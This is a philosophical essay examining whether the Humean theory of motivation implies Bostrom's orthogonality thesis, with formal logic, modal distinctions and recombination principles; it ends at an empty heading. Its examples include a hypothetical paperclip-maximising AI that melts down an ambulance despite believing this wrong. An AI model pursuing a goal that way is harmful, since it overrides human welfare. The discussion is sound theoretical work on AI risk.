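# Does the Humean theory of motivation show that any beliefs can go with any goals?

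## Belief, desire, intelligence and final goals

According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), nobody acts on belief alone. The person must also want something. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an article about artificial minds, is roughly that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. The two claims sound alike, and a reader who accepts the Humean theory can easily assume that the orthogonality thesis follows from it.

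Suppose an agent knows all of physics and wants only paperclips. It can predict an eclipse or design a reactor, it has no false beliefs about what paperclips are good for, and it uses everything it knows to get as many as possible, for no further reason. Bostrom's version is an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can still affect. He also describes a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thinks such machines are easy to conceive of.

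The paperclip agent might be impossible for either of two very different reasons. Perhaps no agent could understand so much and still care about so little. Or perhaps the description is coherent, but nobody could ever build such an agent. We need some terms to distinguish these objections.

### Beliefs and desires

A belief is a state that represents how things are and is mistaken if things are otherwise. If Nora believes that there is tea in the cupboard and the cupboard is empty, she is mistaken and should change her mind. A desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about. If Nora wants tea and there is none, she has made no mistake, and the way to fix the mismatch is to get some tea rather than to stop wanting it.

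The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true when the world matches them, and desires to imperatives, which people fulfil by changing the world. Philosophers still disagree about how to state this comparison literally. Hume drew a similar distinction in the 1730s. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that a "passion", his word for both desires and emotions, is not a copy of anything. When he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall, so his anger cannot misrepresent anything. Most theories today, unlike Hume's, give every desire an object, which is some state of affairs that the person wants. These theories can still be consistent with the claim that wanting something is not a way of taking it to be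 true already.

A desire is said to dispose us to act, rather than simply move us, because we can want something without trying to get it. Janet may want a yellow mango when she has run out of mangoes and can't face going to the shop, though she would try to get one if it were less trouble. Desiring something is therefore usually defined as having a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A stronger desire, or sleep, can keep someone from acting on the disposition. Because the definition includes belief, Janet's desire disposes her to go to the fridge if she thinks there is a mango in it, and to a friend's house if she thinks the friend has one.

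Some philosophers explain desire in terms of pleasure, and others in terms of what holds a person's attention. On another view, which may go back to Socrates, to want something is simply to think it good. The most widely held account explains desire in terms of action. It suits this question, which is about what an agent would pursue, and it also applies to an agent that may feel nothing.

### Final goals and means

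People want most things for the sake of something else. Hume gives an everyday example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later book on morals. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason. He may instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but he cannot give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume argues that the chain cannot go on forever, so something has to be desirable "on its own account".

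A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. In Hume's example, exercise is a means and freedom from pain is the final goal. Philosophers also call desires for final goals "intrinsic" and desires for means "instrumental". The same thing can be both a final goal and a means. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake, and also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble.

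The distinction matters here because desires for means depend on beliefs. Hume says that he may want a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but once someone convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops. A man who does exercises for his health will lose interest in them if he learns that they are ruining it, unless he also likes them for themselves. The paperclip agent wants steel wire because it believes that paperclips are made from it. If it reasons at all well, it cannot keep both that belief and its goal while being completely indifferent to wire. So nobody should claim that any beliefs can go with any desires, and the claim worth examining is limited to final goals.

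### Intelligence without rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", without judging the ends. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use that word to mean more than this, and he takes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, and he has no false belief about Tuesdays that would explain this. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side and needs only the premise that such a man could plan very well, for example by booking his operations for Tuesdays.

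Philosophers and economists use the word "rational" differently. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post, points out that a philosopher may well call someone irrational if their great wish is to count all the blades of grass in the world. An economist will usually ask only whether that person's preferences are consistent and whether they act on them. Bostrom's notion is close to the economist's, but it also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

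This choice of word makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend. Showing that it is irrational to live for paperclips does not count against it. Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on. An agent could still be extremely intelligent in his sense and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Some readers will find the thesis less interesting as a result, since they wanted to know about minds that understand everything. But Bostrom is interested in what different systems would do, and for that purpose a system that is very good at reaching its goals matters a great deal, even if it fails every test of reasonableness.

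Intelligence also differs from knowledge. It is a skill, and it comes in levels. Someone who is good at getting what she wants presumably needs to be good at forming true beliefs, at least about the things she has to handle, but that doesn't settle whether she must come to know everything, or any particular thing. The agent at the start of this section knows all of physics. The claim that this knowledge can go with a love of paperclips is more specific than the claim that a high level of skill can.

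### The two claims

According to the Humean theory of motivation, action always needs a desire as well as a belief. A woman who takes her umbrella because it is raining believes the umbrella will keep her dry, and she wants to stay dry. If she didn't mind getting wet, she could have the same beliefs about the rain and leave the umbrella at home.

The Humean theory comes from Hume's statement that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He gives the example of a merchant adding up accounts. The arithmetic is reasoning, but the merchant does it to find out what sum will pay his debts, and without some such purpose the total would not move him to act. Hume wrote of reason and passion where philosophers now write of belief and desire. The translation is fair enough, because in a later restatement Hume explained that by reason he meant, strictly speaking, the judgement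 of truth and falsehood. His passions also include calm ones, such as kindness to children, which cause so little stir in the mind that people mistake them for reason.

The modern version of the theory owes most to the philosopher Michael Smith, especially his paper *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987). *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) puts the theory in terms of motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why somebody acted. Each motivating reason consists of an intrinsic desire and a separate belief about how to satisfy it.

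Hume also famously wrote that he could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. That is a separate claim, about whether a preference can be contrary to reason. A person could accept that every action needs a desire and still think this preference grossly irrational.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point stands for a possible agent. A paperclip-maximiser could be anywhere from dim to brilliant, and so could an agent with any other goal. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a very simple system to hold in memory.

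Bostrom uses the Humean theory to answer one objection to his thesis. If a sufficiently intelligent agent was bound to acquire certain beliefs, and these beliefs were bound to produce certain motives, then high intelligence would exclude some goals. The objection is strongest when made by a moral realist, who thinks that there are moral facts and can argue that a very intelligent agent would discover them and then want to act well. If the Humean theory is true, the step from beliefs to motives fails, since no belief produces a motive by itself. But Bostrom adds that his thesis "does not presuppose" the theory, and he sketches other ways to defend the thesis if Hume was wrong.

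### Three senses of "possible"

The claim that begins "more or less any level of intelligence *could*" depends heavily on what kind of possibility "could" expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists things that are impossible for quite different reasons. Nobody can be a married bachelor, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of nature forbid it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because no one has built a plane that fast.

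Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if somebody could bring it about with the means available. Each condition is stricter than the one before. A plane that crosses the Atlantic in fifty minutes is physically possible, as far as anyone knows, but not practically possible. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, because the idea involves no contradiction, but it would break a law of nature.

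We can ask three questions about the paperclip agent: whether its description is consistent, whether the laws of nature allow it to exist, and whether anyone could build it. A working example would settle all three, but an argument that the description is consistent would settle only the first. The agent might be physically impossible for reasons unrelated to its goal. Perhaps no physical memory could hold all of physics, but that would also rule out an agent that knows all of physics and wants only to relieve suffering. To find out whether the goal makes a difference, we have to keep the knowledge fixed and change the goal.

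Bostrom writes in a footnote that his thesis makes most combinations of intelligence and goal logically possible, but does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a very intelligent system some chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Anyone who worries about actual machines needs a stronger claim, since many logically possible things will never exist.

A description can be free of contradiction and still fail to describe anything that could exist. Gold with 78 protons in its nucleus involves no contradiction, and before chemists studied gold's atoms, nobody could have ruled it out by reasoning alone. But gold has 79 protons, and many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that a substance with 78 would not be gold, however much it looked like it. They call this kind of impossibility metaphysical. An agent that knows all of physics and wants only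 paperclips might conceivably be impossible in the same way.

Smith's position shows that the Humean theory does not by itself settle whether any beliefs can go with any goals. Like Hume, he explains every action by a desire paired with a belief. But he also argues that all ideal agents share certain intrinsic desires: that everyone have the capacity to learn and to get what they want, and that they themselves not interfere when others use that capacity. An ideal agent, for Smith, is roughly the best example of an agent, one that reliably does what it has most reason to do. A creature that cared only for paperclips would fall short of this standard, though it could still be an agent. These claims are consistent with the Humean theory, because that theory is about what must be present when somebody acts. The woman with the umbrella needed some desire in order to act, but her case does not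 show which desires a person with her beliefs could have had.

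## Why needing a desire does not leave every goal open

The Humean theory of motivation and the claim that any beliefs can go with any final goals have different logical forms, which are easier to compare in symbols. Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly".

Humean theory: □ ∀a ∃d (if a is an action, then d is a desire that a's agent acts on)

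Free recombination: ∀B ∀G ◇ ∃x (x has exactly the beliefs in B, and x has the final goal G)

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every possible action has some desire behind it. Free recombination is the claim that if some possible agent has a given complete set of beliefs, and some possible agent has a given final goal, then a single agent could have both. This requires a possible agent for every such pair, including one that knows all of physics and wants only paperclips.

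According to the Humean theory, no agent can act without a desire. This rules out some agents, but it doesn't imply that any others are possible. Suppose the only possible agents were creatures that love their children, and each of them always acted on a desire. The Humean theory would be true, but free recombination of beliefs and goals would be false, because it requires an enormous variety of possible agents.

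Some Humeans do not accept that their theory is necessarily true. Sinhababu (2009) thinks it is not, and in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* he argues only that it is true of the actions human beings perform or are psychologically capable of performing. If he is right, the theory gives Bostrom less support than it seemed to, because anyone who thinks that some beliefs motivate by themselves could reply that a superintelligent machine might be an agent to which the theory does not apply.

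### Desires that follow from beliefs

One claim does not follow from another if the second could be true while the first is false. Suppose that an agent's beliefs always settled its final goals, and that only two kinds of agent were possible. Agents of the first kind believe that other creatures feel pain and want, for its own sake, to spare them pain. Agents of the second kind lack this belief and want only paperclips.

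All these agents act on desires, so the Humean theory is true. But no agent who believes that other creatures feel pain could want only paperclips, so it is false that any beliefs can go with any goals. Two agents with the same beliefs must also have the same final goals.

Real agents are presumably not like this, and the example does not depend on their being so. But Thomas Nagel defended a position with a similar structure in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguished "unmotivated" desires, which we simply find ourselves with, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by thinking. A sudden urge to touch someone's elbow, an example from May's *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (2013), is unmotivated. Wanting a painkiller because you think it will cure your headache is motivated.

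Everyone agrees that an earlier desire, such as the wish to be rid of a headache, can produce a motivated one. Nagel thought that a belief could sometimes produce one without any earlier desire. Philippa Foot, who accepted Nagel's argument, gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel would agree that the man wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but in his view we can say this simply because the thought of tomorrow moves the man. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved, and it need not be part of what causes him to act.

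Nagel could grant that every action comes with a desire and still hold that beliefs determine some of our desires. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* explains why he wanted this result. If my helping you depends on a desire I happen to have, then I could be callous without making any mistake, and Nagel found that intolerable. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. On the kind of view Nagel's argument supports, the mantis could be moved to spare Pigden's brains just by becoming aware that eating them is wrong, even if she had no earlier wish to do the right thing.

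Pigden thinks Nagel's argument fails. Nagel argues that because the desire follows logically from the description of the action, it may have no causal role. But "Sam is sunburnt" logically implies that there was some sun, and the sun still caused the burn. If Pigden is right, Nagel has not shown that beliefs can produce desires unaided. That does not rescue the inference to free recombination, which requires showing that beliefs cannot produce desires in this way.

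If the mantis still ate the brains, defenders of Nagel's position could say that she was not fully rational. On that reading, the right beliefs fix the desires of rational agents only, so the position does not rule out an irrational mantis, however intelligent.

Smith thinks that the belief that I would want something if I were fully rational can give me a new intrinsic desire for it, as Sinhababu (2008) points out in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*. Each of my actions would still come from a desire and a belief. But a Humean may find this unsatisfying, because the belief seems to produce the motivation while the desire only accompanies it. Sinhababu agrees that something is missing and adds a second principle, which he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!": reasoning can change a desire only if the person reasons from some other desire. Smith's version of the theory has no such principle.

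May and Sinhababu disagree about a case that May adapts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States, comes to believe that she ought to help, and starts giving a few hours a week to a boycott. Sinhababu thinks she already wanted other people not to suffer, and takes her shock at the film as evidence of this desire. May replies that her belief may have produced the desire to help without any earlier desire, and that we often explain each other's actions this way. Both agree that Roberta wanted to help when she helped, so the bare Humean theory is true either way. To decide between their explanations, we would need to know what she wanted before she saw the film.

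Suppose Sinhababu wins. His stronger theory still does not imply free recombination. His dissertation puts part of it in a formula:

∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx))

According to the Humean theory, a belief cannot cause action by itself or through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs. This limits what beliefs can cause, but some beliefs might still always come with certain desires. Perhaps understanding pain requires a kind of nervous system that also makes its owner want to prevent pain in others. Then nobody could have a belief about pain without the desire to prevent it, even though nobody would reason from one to the other, because the same nervous system would produce both.

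### Checking beliefs and desires in pairs

Many Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences", which would exclude this possibility too. Sinhababu takes the phrase to mean that the existence of one does not imply the existence of the other. Even if that is true of every belief and every desire, it does not follow that any set of beliefs can go with any set of desires.

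Anna has been invited to a party. She would like to go if exactly one of her friends Tom and Ruth is there. If neither is there she will be bored, and if both are there they will quarrel. Let b be her belief that Tom is there, c her belief that Ruth is there, and d her desire to go. Each of them is either on or off, and we can suppose that only these four combinations are possible:

| b: believes Tom is there | c: believes Ruth is there | d: wants to go |
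|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| on | off | on |
| off | on | on |
| on | on | off |

In every row, either none or two of the states are on. Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Whether or not Anna believes that Tom is there, she can want to go or not want to go. So neither belief alone implies the desire or excludes it. But the two beliefs, b and c, together determine the desire, d. If she thinks that Tom is there and Ruth isn't, she must want to go.

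Anna wants to go to the party as a means to a pleasant evening, but the arithmetic would be the same if her desire, d, were for a final goal. Checking larger groups of beliefs doesn't help either. Suppose there are ten beliefs and one desire, and a person can again have only an even number of the eleven. Then any nine of the beliefs can vary freely along with the desire, but all ten together determine whether the person has it.

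Metaphysicians face the same problem with the basic constituents of the world. In *Fundamentality and Modal Freedom*, Wang discusses what it would take for these to be "modally free", meaning that any way for each of them to be is compatible with any way for the others to be. She points out that a definition comparing them two at a time misses cases in which two things together constrain a third. She quotes a definition by Jonathan Schaffer that avoids this problem, on which things are freely recombinable if every combination of ways each can be individually is a way they can all be together. Anna's three states fail this test because each can be on, but all three can't be on at once.

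Real final goals are unlikely to follow the even-number rule. More likely, two beliefs together require a desire that neither requires alone. For instance, someone might hold that an agent could believe that other people's pain feels just like its own and still be indifferent to it, and that an agent could believe that its own pain matters no more than anyone else's but doubt that others feel any. On this view, only an agent with both beliefs would have to care about other people's pain. Moral arguments often combine several premises in this way, so showing that no single premise motivates the listener does not refute the argument.

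### If Hume was wrong

Free recombination does not imply the Humean theory either. Every pairing of beliefs and final goals could be possible even if some possible agent sometimes kept a promise just because he believed he had made it, without any desire to keep it. Free recombination would then be true and the Humean theory false.

Bostrom suggests three ways in which his orthogonality thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. One is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. A paperclip-maximiser might feel some reluctance to melt down an ambulance because it believes doing so is wrong, and melt it down anyway. Since the belief gives it a second motive, it would spare the ambulance if two plans would produce the same number of paperclips, but most of the time it would act much like an agent that wanted only paperclips.

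Another possibility is that some beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring any of them. Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a system could be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, yet people could still build it to pursue any goal. Free recombination is a claim about beliefs and desires, so such a system would fall outside its scope without being a counterexample.

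The second suggestion, that an intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs, also shows why orthogonality is weaker than free recombination. In symbols, with L for a level of intelligence, Bostrom's thesis is roughly:

∀L ∀G ◇ ∃x (x has intelligence of level L, and x has the final goal G)

Equally intelligent agents can have different beliefs. Suppose that there is a moral truth M and that anyone who believes M must care about other people. Free recombination is then false, since no agent could believe M and want only paperclips. But a brilliant engineer who had never thought of M could want only paperclips, and the possibility of one such engineer is enough for Bostrom's thesis to hold for that level of intelligence and that goal.

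Free recombination, on the other hand, comes close to implying Bostrom's thesis. If some sets of beliefs are so rich that only a very intelligent agent could hold them, then free recombination implies that a very intelligent agent could have any final goal.

How much weaker Bostrom's thesis is than free recombination depends on how much an intelligent agent is bound to find out. If every agent above a certain level of intelligence would come to believe every truth, including M, then all of them would care about other people, and his thesis would be false for those levels. A moral realist who wants to refute Bostrom therefore has to defend both the claim that sufficient intelligence brings belief in M and the claim that belief in M brings the motive to care about others. Refuting free recombination requires only the second claim, provided that somebody could believe M at all.

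### Seven claims

Several claims go by the name of Hume or of orthogonality, and an argument for one of them is often no help with the next. Starting from the Humean theory, they are:

1. Action needs a desire.
2. No single belief entails a desire.
3. No complete set of beliefs entails a desire.
4. Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.
5. An agent with such a pairing can keep it.
6. The pairing costs nothing extra.
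7. The pairing is likely.

The claims are in the order in which someone who starts with Hume and worries about real machines would have to work through them. They do not get steadily stronger. Claim 3 implies claim 2, because if one belief entailed a desire, so would every set of beliefs that contained it. Anna's case shows that claim 2 does not imply claim 3. Claim 1 implies neither of them.

Free recombination is stronger than claim 3. Perhaps an agent who knew everything could care only about itself or care about everyone equally, but could not care only about paperclips. Its beliefs would then rule out the third goal without requiring either of the other two.

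Claim 4 is Bostrom's thesis without its exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower one, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He also distinguishes two readings of "can exist", that such an agent is possible in theory and that we could build one if we could build artificial intelligence at all.

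Claim 5 is about what happens to an agent's goals over time. An agent might start out very intelligent and devoted to paperclips, then learn something or alter its own program and end up wanting something else. Armstrong sets this question aside and argues only about which states are possible. For claim 4, it would be enough for the agent to have that intelligence and that goal on its first day.

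Claims 4 and 6 differ roughly as weak and strong orthogonality do. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article presenting the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, defines both using the tractability of a goal, meaning how hard it is to work out what would achieve it. Making paperclips is tractable, but making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not, because nothing could achieve it. According to weak orthogonality, for any tractable goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. According to strong orthogonality, this agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself, and it has no difficulty pursuing the goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

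Arbital explains strong orthogonality by imagining that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If strong orthogonality is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be for the money. Strong orthogonality would be false if the agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and if that failure made it worse at planning. Weak orthogonality could still be true in that case, because a paperclip-maximiser could still exist. But it would be at a disadvantage against an equally well-equipped human company paid to make paperclips.

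Claim 7 is the only one that mentions probability. An outcome can be possible but very unlikely, such as a well-shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Because statisticians call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal", a reader may wrongly take him to mean that an agent's intelligence is no evidence of its probable goals.

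Armstrong's article opens with a list of scientists that could be evidence for either kind of claim. It includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. The list shows that high intelligence, at least by human standards, can go with very different characters. To find out whether high intelligence makes some characters more common, we would need to compare scientists with everyone else rather than rely on a few striking examples.

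### Is orthogonality true by definition?

If "intelligence" simply meant whatever gives an agent beliefs but not desires, claim 4 would be almost empty, because anything that brought a goal with it would not count as intelligence. Some critics accuse Bostrom of assuming what he set out to prove in this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related complaint about classical decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. The theory uses separate variables for what an agent knows and what it prefers, and treats them as independent from the start. The article argues that in living things, intelligence developed together with needs, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

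Bostrom's definition avoids the flaw because it names only a skill, which leaves open whether a highly skilled agent would have to have particular goals. We can define strength as the ability to lift heavy things and still discover that all very strong people are tall. Similarly, it could turn out that nobody can predict and plan really well without caring about others. Arbital states explicitly that the thesis should be true in practice rather than by definition.

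The critics have a point about one kind of argument for the thesis. Suppose an artificial agent has a separate component, its utility function, that scores each outcome by how much the agent prefers it, and the rest of the program works out how to get the highest score. Armstrong grants that the thesis is "trivially true" for such an agent, since we could replace its utility function with another. But neural networks and human beings do not obviously have such a component. Anyone who assumed that every intelligent agent has one would be assuming most of the conclusion, and Armstrong goes on to argue about agents that don't.

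Another version of the charge rests on the phrase "means-ends reasoning" in Bostrom's definition. An agent can't be good at finding means to its ends unless it has some ends, so intelligence does involve desire. This is compatible with the thesis, because the fact that every planner must have some goal doesn't imply that there is one goal they must all have, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that they all have the same one.

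Opponents of orthogonality can also try to settle the question by definition, saying that an agent counts as intelligent only if its goals are reasonable. Arbital replies that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star and capture its energy, it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent.

The evidence from living things is harder to dismiss, but it bears on claims other than claim 4. If the animals we know learned what they learned because of what they needed, we may be able to infer which combinations of ability and goal evolution tends to produce, which matters for claim 7. Claim 4 is false only if there is some goal that no possible agent at some level of intelligence could have, including agents with no evolutionary history.

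## Hume's principle that distinct things can exist apart

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that "there is no object, which implies the existence of any other", so long as we consider the objects in themselves. Philosophers call this Hume's dictum. Hume was thinking of causes and effects, but the dictum is about objects of every kind. If it is true and covers states of mind, then no single belief entails a desire, and we don't have to go through beliefs one by one to show this.

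### Hume's argument

The argument has two premises, one about what we can think and one about what is possible. The premise about thought comes from *Of abstract ideas*, another section of Hume's *Treatise*. Hume says that we can distinguish any things that are different, and that we can separate in thought any things that we can distinguish. An apple's colour, taste and smell are united in it, but Hume points out that we can easily tell them apart. So we can think of the smell without the taste.

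Two different words do not always refer to two distinct things. We can talk about the colour of a white marble globe and about its shape, but Hume denies that we can picture either without the other. We distinguish them by comparing the globe with a black marble globe and a white cube, and noticing that it resembles the first in shape and the second in colour. Colour and shape are two aspects of one thing we see, so the principle does not apply to them.

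The other premise is that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. In Hume's words, "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". Millican, in *Hume on Modality*, finds Hume stating or using this principle about thirty times. Hume means "possible" in a very broad sense. We can conceive of letting go of a stone and seeing it fly upwards, so that is possible in his sense, even though the stone will certainly fall. Hume infers that, as far as we can tell by reasoning alone, "any thing may produce any thing", and that we learn only from experience what does.

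Clay, in *Hume's Separability Principle, his Dictum, and their Implications*, reconstructs how the dictum follows. Write Ex for "x exists". The argument starts by supposing that the dictum is false, and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that x and y are distinct, and that □(Ex → Ey): necessarily, if x exists, so does y.
2. Then ¬◇(Ex ∧ ¬Ey): it is impossible for x to exist without y.
3. Whatever is conceivable is possible, so nobody can conceive that x exists and y does not.
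4. But x and y are distinct, so somebody can conceive of x without conceiving of y.
5. Anyone who can do that can conceive that x exists and y does not.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so no two distinct things can be related as line 1 supposes.

Line 5 is easy to overlook. A child can think about water without thinking about hydrogen, but that doesn't mean she can coherently conceive of water without hydrogen. Leaving something out of a thought is different from thinking that it is absent. Clay notes that Hume assumes this step and that it follows from Hume's views about existence, but most people today don't share those views. Line 3 is also controversial, since philosophers disagree about how far conceiving of something shows that it is possible.

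The argument also proves too much, because it implies that a complex idea, which is not identical to any one of its parts, could exist without them. Hume held that a belief implies an idea and is "something more" than that idea, which the dictum as derived above would forbid. Clay favours a repair by the philosopher Hsueh Qu, who restricts the principle to things that are "really different", meaning that they are not identical and neither is part of the other. The restricted principle allows a wall to require its bricks, because they are parts of it.

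Qu's restriction still allows the two things to overlap, which is a problem for free recombination. Take three complexes, ABC, DEF and CD. None is part of another, and each can exist without either of the others. But if ABC and DEF both exist, then C and D exist, and so does CD, assuming that a complex exists whenever its parts do. As with Anna's two beliefs about the party, two things together necessitate a third that neither necessitates alone. Anyone who wants things to combine freely should require that they share no parts.

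Millican notes that Hume stopped stating the separability principle after the *Treatise*. Clay argues that Hume still needed it, because his later argument about the stone works only if distinct things can be conceived apart.

### What the dictum means today

According to the philosopher Jessica Wilson, present-day supporters of Hume's dictum don't accept his argument for it. They have also made the dictum more precise. In her formulation, there are no metaphysically necessary connections between wholly distinct, intrinsically typed entities. Without these qualifications, the dictum would have easy counterexamples.

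The dictum rules out only metaphysically necessary connections, so it is consistent with connections that are necessary given the laws of nature. Given those laws, a dropped stone must fall, but under different laws it might not.

The phrase "wholly distinct" excludes cases like the wall and its bricks. deRosset (2008), in *Production and Necessity*, gives the example of the set containing only the Eiffel Tower, which could not exist without the Eiffel Tower but is not separate from it in the relevant way. Wilson (2010), in *From constitutional necessities to causal necessities*, lists further pairs that are only partly distinct. For instance, a scarlet thing must be red, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Her list also includes certain physical and mental states, which are only partly distinct according to philosophers who think the mind is physical.

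"Intrinsically typed" means we classify each thing by what it is like in itself, ignoring its relations to anything else. Sam's sunburn implies that there was some sun, but only because we classify sunburns by their cause. Described intrinsically, Sam has red, inflamed skin, which a lamp could have caused. Similarly, a woman can't be a widow unless she had a husband, but someone intrinsically identical to her might never have married.

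The word "connection" also needs some care. The Queen and the Eiffel Tower could not have been the same thing, so they are necessarily related by being different from each other. deRosset says that defenders of the dictum have to distinguish mere relations like this one from real connections, such as one thing's producing another. He finds the distinction vague but indispensable.

Wilson also asks why anybody should believe the dictum in this modern form. It might be analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean, or synthetic a priori, meaning not true by definition but knowable by reflection, without observation. She thinks there is a good initial case for each, but argues that both cases fail. At least her conclusion about analyticity is easy to accept, since someone who says that the Queen could not have had different parents may be wrong but doesn't seem to have misunderstood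 the word "distinct". Wilson leaves open that the dictum could be justified indirectly, for example because the best theory of what is possible relies on it.

### Generating possibilities

The dictum, as Clay derives it, is about whether one thing can exist *without* another, but the paperclip agent's knowledge of physics and love of paperclips must exist *together*. Even if beliefs don't entail any desire, they might still rule one out. To show that the agent is possible, we need a principle that also denies that one thing can necessarily exclude another.

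David Lewis provided one in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours, each a universe with no connection in space or time to any other, and he wanted to make sure there were enough of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* explains, his recombination principle has two halves:

- Anything can coexist with anything. Given any possible objects, some world contains duplicates of them all, as many as you like and in any arrangement, "size and shape permitting".
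- Anything can fail to coexist with anything else. Given any objects in a world and any others that are independent of them, some world contains duplicates of the former and none of the latter.

If there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, there could be a dragon beside a unicorn. And if a talking head could exist on a living body, an exact duplicate of it could exist with no body attached. Lewis writes of duplicates because he holds that each object exists in only one possible world.

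The proviso about size and shape is needed for a mathematical reason. Suppose one enormous world contained separate duplicates of everything in every possible world, and let K be the number of electrons in it. We can pick a non-empty set of those electrons in 2^K − 1 ways, and for each choice there should be a possible world that keeps those electrons and drops the others. The enormous world would have to contain a separate duplicate of each of these worlds, and so at least 2^K − 1 electrons, which is more than K whenever K is greater than one, even if K is infinite. Peter Forrest and David Armstrong used an argument of this kind against Lewis, who can reply that no spacetime is big enough to hold all those duplicates. *Island Universes* (2013) defends a version of the principle that needs no such limit, by letting a possibility involve several worlds together. The difficulty doesn't affect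 the paperclip agent, because it needs no more room than an agent with the same knowledge and kinder goals.

In *A Combinatorial Theory of Possibility* (1989), David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of *General Purpose Intelligence*) argued that possible worlds are useful fictions, made by rearranging the objects and properties of the actual world, rather than other universes that really exist. In his view, the simplest properties and relations can combine with the simplest objects in every way, and everything else that is possible follows from those combinations.

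Lewis (1992) points out in his *Critical Notice* of David Armstrong's book that the possibilities we get by rearranging things depend on which things we rearrange. If the smallest elements are particles, we can put the head and neck of an emu on the body of a kangaroo, but we can't give a particle the mass of an electron and the charge of a quark. Armstrong's elements are properties, so he can make new kinds of particles too. A similar choice arises with minds. Rearranging whole agents never gives us a new pairing of beliefs and goals, so to get one we would have to rearrange the states inside them.

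### Two objects and two properties

Suppose the actual world contains just two simple objects, a and b, and two simple properties, F and G. Each object either has or lacks each property, which gives four yes-or-no questions and 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

David Armstrong would not count all of them, because he thinks an object with no properties at all makes no sense. That leaves three options for each object: F only, G only, or both. So there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. He also denies that it matters which object is which. Lewis describes David Armstrong's objects as "interchangeable hooks" on which the properties hang, so a world where a has F and b has G is the same possibility as one where they are swapped. In this table, cells with the same number are the same possibility:

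| | b has F only | b has G only | b has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a has F only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a has G only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| a has both | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The two objects and two properties therefore give six possibilities, or a few more if worlds can contain only one of the objects.

Possibilities 3, 5 and 6 all contain something that is both F and G. If F and G excluded each other, five of the nine cells would disappear, leaving only possibilities 1, 2 and 4. We would then be wrong to infer from recombination that the other three were open.

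### Colours that exclude each other

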